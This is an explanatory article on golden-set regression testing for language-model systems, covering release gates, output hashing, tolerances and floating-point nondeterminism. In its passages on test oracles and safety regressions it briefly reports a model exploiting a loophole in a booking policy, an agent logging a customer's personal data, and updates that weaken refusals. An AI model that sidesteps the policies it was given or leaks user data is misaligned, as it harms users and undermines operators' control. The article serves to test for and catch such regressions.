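# Golden-set regression testing for machine-learning systems: output hashing, tolerances and missed safety regressions

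## What a golden-set test is and where it sits in a release pipeline

A golden-set test is an automated check that a team runs each time it changes a machine-learning system. The team keeps a fixed, versioned collection of reference inputs, called the golden set. With each input it stores either an output from an earlier version or a property that any acceptable output must have. A script runs the changed system on these inputs, checks the results against the stored outputs or properties, and blocks the release if they differ too much. The method comes from ordinary software engineering, where a program usually gives the same output for the same input. Much of the difficulty of golden-set testing arises because language models often give different outputs for the same input.

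### Integration, delivery and the gate

Two programmers' changes can each work alone but break the product when combined. Continuous integration is a way to find such problems within hours. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) describes a team whose members merge their work into a shared codebase at least once a day, while an automated build turns the source code into a running program and tests it after every merge. Many of the tests existed before the change, and re-running them is called regression testing. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version and no longer is. Under Fowler's standard, a single failing test fails the whole build.

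Continuous delivery extends the same discipline to the point of release. *Continuous Delivery* (Fowler, 2013) defines it as keeping software in a state where the team could release it at any time, though the team may choose to wait. Under continuous deployment, every change that passes testing goes to users automatically. Continuous delivery relies on a deployment pipeline. *Patterns*, a page on the Continuous Delivery website, describes a pipeline in which every change starts a first stage of quick tests lasting a few minutes, and passing that stage starts slower, more thorough tests. It also recommends building the package only once, so that users receive the same package that was tested.

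A gate is a pipeline step that lets a change through or blocks it, depending on test results. Running a large model on many inputs takes longer and costs more than an ordinary unit test, so golden-set tests tend to run in the later stages. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) places them there, in batch jobs whose reports determine whether a version moves on to production. Some gates have more than two outcomes. The one in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), built for a system of several cooperating language-model agents, can promote a version, hold it, or roll it back.

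### Recording what a program does

Programmers used stored outputs as tests long before language models, under the name golden master testing. Michael Feathers, who wrote the programming book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, coined another name for it, the characterization test. To write most tests, a programmer has to know what the code should do. Feathers's *Characterization Testing* covers the case where a team has to change old code and nobody is sure what it should do. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, reads the real output from the failure message, and pastes that output in as the expected value. The test then passes until someone changes the code's behaviour.

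Feathers illustrates this with a short function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. It returns nothing when given an empty pair of angle brackets. He declines to call that a bug, because whether it is one depends on what people use the function for. Early in his career, he fixed a bug and then heard complaints from users who had relied on it. He concludes that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification.

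The same function shows that a recorded output can be wrong. When the code meets a less-than sign, it skips to the next slash or closing bracket, or to the end of the text if there is neither. Tracing the code by hand shows that it turns "Keep the dose < 5 mg" into "Keep the dose". A characterization test would store the truncated sentence as the expected output, and every later version that repeated the mistake would pass. If a programmer fixed the function to keep the whole sentence, the test would fail even though the output had improved.

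Language models also produce cases like the repaired function. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the booking policy while working on a flight-booking problem from a public benchmark. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic thinks the model found a better solution for the user. An airline might disagree, and so might a reviewer checking whether the model follows the policies it has been given.

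### The oracle problem

Researchers call the underlying difficulty the test oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that tells acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, and for most software nobody has an automatic one that is fully reliable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the terms a formal shape. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let *D* be the oracle that the team really has. For an observed behaviour *a*:

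- *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right: *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*.
- *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is right: *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*.

An exact comparison with stored outputs is unsound because it accepts the truncated dose, and incomplete because it rejects the repaired sentence.

Regression testing uses such an oracle anyway. Barr and colleagues observe that it implicitly assumes the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing functions. How safe that assumption is depends on the change. When a programmer corrects a fault, the desired behaviour stays the same and the old oracle still applies. When a programmer adds a feature, the team has to extend the oracle, and when the requirements change, it has to replace the parts of the old oracle that conflict with them. Swapping one language model for another fits none of these cases neatly, because the wording of most answers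 can change even if the requirements don't.

### Sameness and correctness

People use the term "golden set" for two things. One is a collection of outputs saved from an accepted earlier version. Those outputs, or scores computed from them, serve as a baseline for testing whether a new version matches the earlier one. The other is a collection of expert-written answers, or of properties an answer must have, used to test whether the new version's outputs are correct.

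Zhou's golden-set test checks correctness. In the proposed framework, which is supported by one case study, domain experts pair representative questions with reference answers or required facts. If a user of a clinical research platform asks about a visit window (the range of days in which a trial participant's appointment may fall), the answer must contain the right numbers and conditions, but its wording can vary.

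Some properties can be tested without a written expected answer. In *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, Yan trains a small model to predict which Titanic passengers survived, then changes one detail of a passenger at a time. Changing the surname should not affect the prediction. Changing a first-class woman into a man should lower the predicted chance of survival, and it does, from 1.0 to 0.56. The tester still has to know beforehand how the answer should change, which is easy for the Titanic but much harder for something like advice to a person in distress.

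A sameness set takes little work to build, since the team only has to run the old version and save its outputs. It can also reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but a person then has to judge whether each change matters. A correctness set takes expert time to build and covers only what the experts wrote down. Teams can combine the two by applying the same correctness checks to the old and new versions and comparing the verdicts. Zhou recommends this approach for a regression suite because it allows the text to differ but flags a new factual error or a weaker refusal.

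A fixed standard is also useful alongside the comparison with the last version. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course page, points out that comparing a new model with its predecessor finds sudden degradation but can miss slow degradation. If a gate allows each release to score up to one percentage point below the previous one, ten releases could lose ten points without any of them failing. A fixed minimum score would stop the decline at the level the team had set.

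### What a language model returns

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which the caller usually controls. If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

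The serving software normally picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead. Callers usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. It suits testing because it removes the deliberate randomness, but outputs can still vary because tiny numerical differences may reverse the order of two nearly equal logits.

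A golden-set test can compare versions by their logits, their tokens, their finished text, or a verdict on that text. The strictest comparison uses a hash, a short value computed from the output that in practice changes if even one bit of the output changes. Looser comparisons set a tolerance, the largest difference from the baseline that the test accepts.

### One run, from change to verdict

A run begins with a change, such as an edit to the code or a new set of weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. A reworded prompt also counts, and Zhou's list includes major updates to the documents that the system looks up before it answers. A new compiler or new hardware can also alter the underlying arithmetic. If a team rents its model from a provider, the provider may update the model without any change to the team's own files, and a pipeline triggered only by changes to those files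 will miss the update. Running the tests on a schedule helps. The sample configuration in Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* starts them at two o'clock every night, and also whenever someone proposes an edit to the files that steer the system.

Next the script pins the configuration by fixing the exact version of everything except the change under test. Fowler recommends the same for ordinary builds, where anyone who retrieves last year's source code should also be able to get last year's compiler. A language-model test also has to pin the model version, the prompt and the temperature. Otherwise the team cannot tell which of several possible causes made a comparison fail.

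Then the team runs the system on the inputs and checks its outputs against the golden set. Anthropic's page illustrates these steps with an invented case at an insurance company. The system is a coding agent, a language model that edits software on its own. Its instruction file forbids logging the contents of requests and responses because they can contain personal data. One task in the golden set asks the agent to add debug logging to a service that reports the status of claims.

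Someone shortens the instruction file and drops the line about logging, which looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The edit triggers the tests. For this task, the script fetches the code as it stood before the logging work, adds the shortened instruction file, removes the checks from the agent's working copy, and gives the agent the task. Four of the five checks pass, including the one that searches for tagged fields. The fifth fails because the agent has logged the whole response, including an untagged free-text field that holds a customer's name and phone number. The gate blocks the edit, and the line goes back into the file.

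The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such tests succeed. It does show how much can depend on a single check, because the edit would have gone through without the fifth check.

Teams can choose how many failures a gate tolerates. Anthropic's sample blocks a change if any test case fails, but according to the same page, a team may set a lower pass threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says a regression suite should pass at nearly 100%. It separates regression suites from capability tests, which start with a low pass rate because they measure things the system cannot yet do. Once the system passes a capability test reliably, the team can move that test into the regression suite.

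The insurer's test stores required properties, so a successful change leaves the golden set as it was. If a test stores outputs instead, the team keeps them as the baseline when the gate blocks a change. When a change goes through and alters the outputs, the team may replace the stored outputs with the new ones, which is called re-baselining. Whoever approves the replacement is in effect accepting the new behaviour as correct. Any error that person misses becomes the expected output for the next run, like the truncated dose.

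### Safety regressions

A safety regression is a regression that raises the chance of harm. The clearest example is a weakened refusal. An assistant on a clinical research platform that should only answer questions about the software might, after an update, name a drug to give a patient when the earlier version declined to. Zhou lists degraded refusals after a model change among the failures that a frozen regression suite should detect.

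A system can also become more dangerous in cases that involve no refusal. For example, a user writes that he has stopped taking his prescribed medication and doesn't plan to tell his doctor. The earlier version urged him to call the doctor, and the new one congratulates him on trusting himself. The new answer may well be warmer and better written, so a check that scores tone or fluency could rate the change as an improvement. Regression is defined relative to the earlier version, so if both versions congratulate him, nothing has regressed and a test that checks for sameness passes.

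*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives a first idea of what a gate can catch. The testers deliberately broke the prompt of a ticket-handling system and tested it on a sample of 60 from each of two datasets. When they removed key safety constraints, the share of outputs that passed the policy check fell below the latest baseline by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked the change both times. A second altered prompt, meant to change how the system routed tickets, lowered the pass rate by only 8 points and 2 points, and the gate blocked that change too.

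The first result was easy to catch because nearly every output broke the policy, so a handful of inputs would have been enough. The 2-point fall is harder to interpret because it amounts to about one output in a sample of 60. A gate that failed a release over one output would also block harmless changes whenever a single answer happened to differ.

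## Hashing outputs: what a match proves and when it breaks

Golden-set tests that compare hashes usually use SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice a team can treat data with equal hashes as identical.

### The procedure

For each reference input, the script goes through five steps:

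1. Run the system on the input with the pinned configuration.
2. Canonicalise the output, which means rewriting it into one standard form. The script replaces timestamps, request identifiers and anything else that differs on every run with fixed placeholders, puts named fields in a fixed order, and writes numbers in a fixed format.
3. Serialise the result, turning it into a definite sequence of bytes.
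4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
5. Compare it with the hash for this input in the manifest, a file that lists the accepted version's hashes, and fail the test if the two differ.

The test passes when SHA-256(*c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ))) = *m*ᵢ for every *i*, where *f* is the system, *c* performs steps 2 and 3, and *m*ᵢ is the stored hash for input *x*ᵢ.

The second step matters because programs can write the same content in many ways. Suppose an assistant returns its answers as JSON, a text format made of named fields. One run gives `{"score": 4.50, "label": "refuse"}` and the next gives `{"label":"refuse","score":4.5}`. A program reads the same two fields from both, but the bytes differ and so do the hashes. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules that turn both into the second form. The rules remove spaces between elements, sort the field names, allow only one way of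 writing each number, and encode the text in UTF-8.

The canonicalisation rules leave some decisions to the team. They keep lists in their original order, so an assistant that cites the same three documents in a different order gets a new hash unless the team sorts the list first. They also do not change the characters in text. The letter "é" can be a single Unicode character or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical but hash differently. Numbers keep the full precision of the 64-bit format that most software uses, so tiny numerical differences also change the hash.

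Rundgren and colleagues give no rule for timestamps, so the team has to write its own, and each rule makes the test miss some changes. If a clinic's assistant confirms appointments and the script replaces every date with a placeholder before hashing, a confirmation with the wrong day hashes the same as one with the right day. Replacing only the field that holds the message's creation time would avoid this.

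### A manifest in use

A public software project for evaluating climate models documents a working manifest in Climate REF's *Regression baselines and the CI coupling gate*. The project runs standard calculations on climate-model output and checks that code changes don't alter the results by accident. Its code reference, Climate REF's *climate_ref_core.regression*, lists these fields:

| Field | Content |
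|---|---|
| `committed` | The SHA-256 hash of each small text file of results, which sits next to the code |
| `native` | The hash and size of each large output file, such as a plot or a grid of data, which sits in a separate store |
| `catalog_hash` | A hash of the catalogue of input data behind the baseline |
| `test_case_version` | A whole number that must rise before a new baseline can go through |
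| `diagnostic_version` | The version of the calculation that produced the baseline |
| `schema` | The version of the manifest format, currently 2 |

The catalogue hash ties the baseline to its inputs, and the gate fails if the catalogue has changed without a new baseline. A golden set of prompts needs the same protection. If someone deletes the five hardest prompts, the output hashes for the remaining prompts still match, but a hash of the whole set would change.

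The gate also fails if the small result files differ from those on the main branch but `test_case_version` has not changed. An author who intends to change the results has to raise the number, so reviewers see both edits together. According to Climate REF's *Changelog*, the command that produces new baselines has raised the number automatically since release 0.20.0 in October 2026. A higher number is now weaker evidence that somebody judged the new results to be right, because running the command is enough to raise it.

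Climate REF uses these hashes to protect the stored baseline against unannounced edits, and doesn't require newly computed results to match a hash. To test new code, it rebuilds the small result files from the stored large ones and checks whether the bytes are equal. If they aren't, the script reads both files and accepts numbers that differ by up to one part in 100,000. When the large files are missing, the gate skips this check, so only human review checks a deliberate change to the baseline.

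The release notes for July 2026 describe differences that would have made an exact comparison fail. Some results contained a version stamp taken from the date of the run, and others contained the name of the computing platform, so the baselines changed even though the science had not. Climate REF instead derived the stamp from the calculation's version and replaced the platform name with a placeholder. In another calculation, a global average differed by about one part in a million between platforms, which was enough to fail the regression check. The developers switched that calculation to higher precision and made the general tolerance ten times looser.

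### What a match proves

A match proves that the system produced the same canonical bytes as the accepted version on the test inputs. This is useful evidence when a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the weights are the same. Suppose that in the earlier example of two possible tokens with logits 2 and 1, the first token begins a refusal, and an update moves the logits to 1.1 and 1.0. Greedy decoding still picks the refusal, so if the rest of the answer is also unchanged, the hash matches. But for users whose answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, the chance that the reply begins with a refusal has dropped from 73% to 52%.

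Nor does a match show that the output is correct, because the stored output may itself be wrong, like the truncated dose.

The test also gives limited evidence about inputs outside the golden set. Suppose an update changes the answer to one prompt in a thousand, and the golden set holds 200 prompts drawn at random from the same traffic. All 200 hashes would match about 82% of the time, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the update affects only a kind of prompt that the set lacks, the hashes would match every time.

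A test run can pass without checking everything it was meant to check. In September 2026, Climate REF fixed integration tests that had been passing silently when their test data was missing or out of date. A hash test should therefore check that it received every expected output before it reports a match.

### What a mismatch leaves out

The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. On average, about half of the 256 bits change whether an edit is one letter or a whole page, so comparing two hashes doesn't show how much the text changed.

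So the test fails in the same way whether the new version corrected a typing error or lost a refusal. It also fails in the same way whether the model has started refusing to give dangerous advice or started giving it. To find out which happened, somebody has to read both outputs, which is possible only if the team kept the old output as well as its hash.

When a stored file fails its hash check in Climate REF, the error message gives the file's name and the two hashes, whereas a failed comparison within a tolerance produces a list of every value that differs and its location in the file. In September 2026, the developers added a report to give reviewers similar detail about the large data files. According to Climate REF, the report gives each variable's minimum, maximum and mean, the largest differences, and the number of cells that changed. A release later the same day marked differences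 up to a billionth of the variable's magnitude as noise, so that variation between machines would not hide real changes.

### Rounding before hashing

A model's numbers often differ in their last digits between machines, because computers round intermediate results and may add them in a different order. One remedy is to round the numbers before hashing them. Climate REF's *climate_ref_core.regression._quantise* describes such a step, which rounds the numbers in the stored result files to seven significant figures so that reviewers don't have to look through meaningless changes in the last digits.

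Rounding makes false alarms rarer but can't remove them. If a team rounds to three decimal places, a score of 0.1234996 becomes 0.123. On another machine the same score comes out one millionth higher, at 0.1235006, and becomes 0.124. The scores lie on opposite sides of the rounding boundary at 0.1235, so the hash changes.

How often this happens depends on the width of the rounding grid, Δ, which is also the distance between neighbouring boundaries. Let a value move by δ, where δ is smaller than Δ. If the value is equally likely to start anywhere between two boundaries, it crosses one only when it starts within δ of the boundary ahead of it. The probability of that is δ/Δ. For *n* values with independent positions on the grid, the probability that none crosses a boundary and the hash survives is

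(1 − δ/Δ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*n*δ/Δ).

With δ = 0.000001 and Δ = 0.001, each value has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing. A hash of 1,000 values still matches about 37% of the time, and a hash of 10,000 values less than 0.01% of the time. The 10,000-value test almost always fails even when nothing has changed, so a failure is almost no evidence of a change.

A coarser grid reduces the false alarms but also hides real changes. Throughout the table, δ is 0.000001. In the last column, a real change moves a single value by 0.004 and the others stay the same.

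| Grid width Δ | Hash of 1,000 values survives the noise | Hash of 10,000 values survives the noise | Hash misses a real change of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 96% |

No row does well on both counts for 10,000 values. Storing the numbers and accepting differences of up to 0.001 would do better, since that test ignores every shift of a millionth and always catches the shift of 0.004. The hash saves storage but discards the distances this test needs.

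The formula assumes that values are spread evenly over the grid. Values that tend to sit exactly on a rounding boundary will cross it more often, while noise this small won't change how whole numbers round. At seven significant figures, the grid spacing is at most one part in a million of the value, so a discrepancy of about that size, like the one between platforms in July 2026, will usually change the rounded number.

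Climate REF chose seven significant figures to keep the rounding error ten times smaller than its tolerance at the time, which was one part in a million. But for a number just above 1, the rounding error can reach half that tolerance. The looser tolerance that the project adopted in July leaves a much safer margin.

### Where exact hashes work

Exact hashes suit anything that a computer copies or transforms without floating-point arithmetic, the simplest case being a file of model weights. Hashing the file before loading it reveals a damaged download or the wrong version. It also shows whether the weights are the same, which matching outputs can't establish.

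Prompt templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, are also good candidates for hashing. So are tokenised inputs, because the model receives its tokens as a list of whole numbers. Suppose a software update starts cutting long conversations from the front, which removes the safety instructions at the top. The token list changes, so the hash check fails before the model produces any output. This check works however much the model's answers vary, provided that the golden set contains a conversation long enough to trigger the cut.

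The same applies to preprocessing code, which prepares data for the model, if its results are exact, such as cleaned text or whole-number pixel values. Some model outputs are exact too, such as the number of the department that should handle a support ticket. For outputs this short, the team may as well store the value instead of a hash, so that a failure shows both the old answer and the new one.

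Hashing the instruction file would have caught the insurer's deleted line about logging, but it would also have flagged every harmless rewording. The behavioural check took longer to run, but it showed that the deletion mattered.

### Hashes that preserve some distance

SHA-256 is designed to give similar inputs unrelated hashes. A locality-sensitive hash is designed to give them similar hashes, so comparing two hashes gives a rough idea of how far apart the original data were. One simple version treats a list of numbers as an arrow in space, draws random planes through the origin, and stores one bit per plane to record which side the arrow is on. The probability that a plane separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180°. With 256 planes, arrows 1° apart differ in one or two bits on average, and arrows at right angles differ in about 128.

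*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the internal numbers of a language model, so that customers who rent a model can check that the provider is running the advertised one and not a cheaper substitute. With each answer, the provider sends a short proof built from the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. In the smallest model tested, this list has 4,096 entries. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 entries with the largest magnitude and packs their positions and values into the coefficients of a polynomial. Each proof is 258 bytes.

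The verifier feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting numbers with those in the proof. Computers store each number as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For the 16-bit format used in most of the experiments, the verifier accepts the proof if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 units and a median of at most 8. The polynomial only saves space, so the tolerance comes from these limits and from the choice of large entries.

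Large entries are more stable because rounding errors mostly disturb small ones. Across 2,000 queries, at the 2,048th token of the answer, the exponents agreed for 99.5% of the top 128 entries but only 91.5% of all 4,096. Even 99.5% is too low for an exact hash, because if the errors were independent, all 128 exponents would agree only about half the time. Ong and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier scheme that applied a cryptographic hash to these internal numbers.

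When they ran the same model on different graphics processors and with different software for one of its main operations, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 125 differed when they used a different model, and at least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to the prompt, even a short one to praise tacos. The method classified every case correctly, but the team had set the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, so it could still make errors on new hardware.

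Verification is also fast, because the verifier can process a finished answer all at once, while the provider had to generate it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a reasoning model partly on answers from computers its organisers did not control. The project used TOPLOC to audit those answers up to 100 times faster than the computers could generate them.

A team that hosts its own model could use the method to check a release by feeding the accepted version's answers through the new version and counting mismatches. The count would roughly show how much the model's internal numbers had changed, but not whether its behaviour had become more harmful. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect than the large changes they tested. A light fine-tune that weakened refusals might therefore stay within the limits,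 while a safer replacement model would probably exceed them.

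## Why the same input gives different outputs, and what repeatable runs cost

An exact comparison is useful only if an unchanged system gives the same output twice, and language models often don't.

Some of the variation is deliberate, because a temperature above zero makes the serving software draw tokens at random. A seed, the starting number for the random-number generator, is meant to make the draws repeat, but it can fail when a server handles several requests together. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Seeded answers changed in all 20 cases where a neighbouring request used a different sampling method.

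Sometimes the input changes without the tester noticing. An assistant that searches the web or looks up an appointment gets whatever the source contains that day. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models can also insert the current date before the user's message. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that when a test ran across midnight, the changed date made outputs differ for up to 37.6% of prompts. Hashing the tokenised input would expose the changed input at once.

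The system can change too, through new hardware, an upgraded library or a provider's unannounced update.

Answers can differ even when the prompt, weights, software and hardware stay the same and the temperature is zero. The causes are that computers round numbers and that the server is also handling other people's requests.

### The order of additions

In ordinary mathematics, regrouping a sum never changes the total. In floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, it can, as an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

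- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 significant digits. Writing 1e20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22, so the computer rounds the sum to 1e20 and loses the 0.1. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

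A language model computes its logits from sums of thousands of products, usually in a low-precision format. The common choice is BF16, which stores a number's digits in only 7 of its 16 bits, compared with 10 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Between the values 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

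Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the text only when the top two logits are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

At a temperature of 1, the gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The gap was therefore about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A single BF16 step is enough to explain the change if the logits lie between 16 and 32.

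Once the two runs produce different tokens, they continue from different texts. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens were often identical, but after the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no further text in common.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often the top two logits nearly tie. Across 2.6 million positions in the answers of three models, the two were within 0.1 of each other about 1% of the time, and within 0.001 about once in 10,000 positions. Moving to a different type of graphics processor typically shifted the gap between them by 0.063 in BF16.

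These figures give a rough estimate of how often answers diverge. Suppose the share of gaps smaller than *x* is 0.1*x*, which is within the range they measured. Only shifts in one direction can reverse the order, so the chance that a given token flips is about

½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3%.

A 100-token answer then has a 27% chance of diverging somewhere, and a 1,000-token answer has a 96% chance, so a golden set of one-line answers will match far more often than one of long explanations. With FP32 arithmetic, the typical shift was between 0.00002 and 0.00004, which lowers the chance for 1,000 tokens to 0.1% or 0.2%. The risk never reaches zero, because cutting the noise tenfold cuts flips only about tenfold.

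### Server load and batch invariance

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that outputs differ because a graphics processor finishes its parallel work in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave the same bits every time, and the operations that generate text normally don't depend on which part finishes first.

The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time, varies with load. In a large batch, each processor core can work out a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums among them and adds up the partial totals. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding. A user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, although no other user's text leaks into it.

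Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. A hash test that used the most common completion as its baseline would have failed on 922 of the 1,000 runs.

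The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on the other requests processed with it. This requires new kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor. A standard kernel might split a sum over 1,000 items into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next, whereas a batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of a fixed size, such as three of 256 and a remainder of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

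Xin and colleagues measured how load affects correctness by giving a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A gate that compared hashes would have flagged all 790 problems, while one that checked only the total score would have missed the 33 changed answers.

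Load can also change what a system does. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function. The model made a different call on two of them when the shape of the batch changed.

### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on every combination of two types of graphics processor, two processor counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), always with greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation across these 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

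| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 | 119 tokens | 0 |

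With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so 9.2 points is a little under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. A gate that blocks any five-point drop on a small set could block a release just because the test had moved to another machine.

The variation in length is probably more informative, since it does not depend on a handful of right or wrong answers. Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens, so there are many points where a rounding error can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. On the 500-problem set, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

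FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

### Changing the hardware

Even with batch-invariant kernels, two types of graphics processor can give different outputs, because each type may split the sums differently and round differently inside its fastest circuits. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three generations of Nvidia processor. In BF16, the models produced different text on at least one pair of processors for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

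One cause of differing outputs is autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest. The search chose the same version on all three processors for only three of nine operations. When it was repeated on one processor, the chosen version changed for one of the nine. Reinstalling a test server could therefore make outputs stop matching an exact baseline, even if every version number stayed the same.

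The ReproFuse system switches off autotuning, avoids the circuits whose rounding Nvidia does not document, and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the calculation. It covers the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. LayerCast left differences between processors in 5 of 12 combinations of model and test, affecting up to 0.51% of problems, while ReproFuse left one differing problem in total. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

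### What a deterministic mode has to guarantee

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source servers, now offer modes built on batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode. But besides varying which requests share a batch, a server may also read a long prompt in one pass or in several pieces, and it may reuse saved work when two prompts begin the same way.

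*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference as a property of the whole server. With the weights, number formats, hardware and software fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler must get the same tokens and bit-for-bit identical logits at every output position that both reach. One run may stop earlier than the other, but its output must match the start of the longer one. The definition covers only repeatability, so a server that always computed the same wrong logits would satisfy it.

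They tested both servers by comparing pairs of runs that should have given identical logits. This table shows how many pairs matched for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

| What differed between the runs | vLLM, normal | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, normal | SGLang, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 70 of 296 | 242 of 296 | 81 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| The size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
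| Whether the model was writing the text or reading it back | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
| Whether the server reused saved work | 3 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The figures for the two special modes come from runs with the Triton attention kernel, one of two available. The other kernel also gave mismatches in every row. On a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched all 784 pairs with either kernel, while SGLang's deterministic mode matched them all with only one.

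A mismatch in the logits may not change any token, and Qin and colleagues say it is not necessarily a bug. Other teams got better results with other models. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant on two larger models, and Qi and colleagues found that vLLM's mode repeated its output in all 80 conditions they tried. A team that relies on exact matches therefore has to check its own combination of model, server and kernel.

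Qin and colleagues also gave the name Vosti to the server they built to meet their definition. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, each running on a single graphics processor. The researchers support the guarantee with machine-checked proofs, so it does not rest on testing alone. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either server's normal mode.

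### What repeatable output costs

The built-in modes are slow because they run every request without the fastest kernels. In one test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to switch modes and the rate fell to 415.

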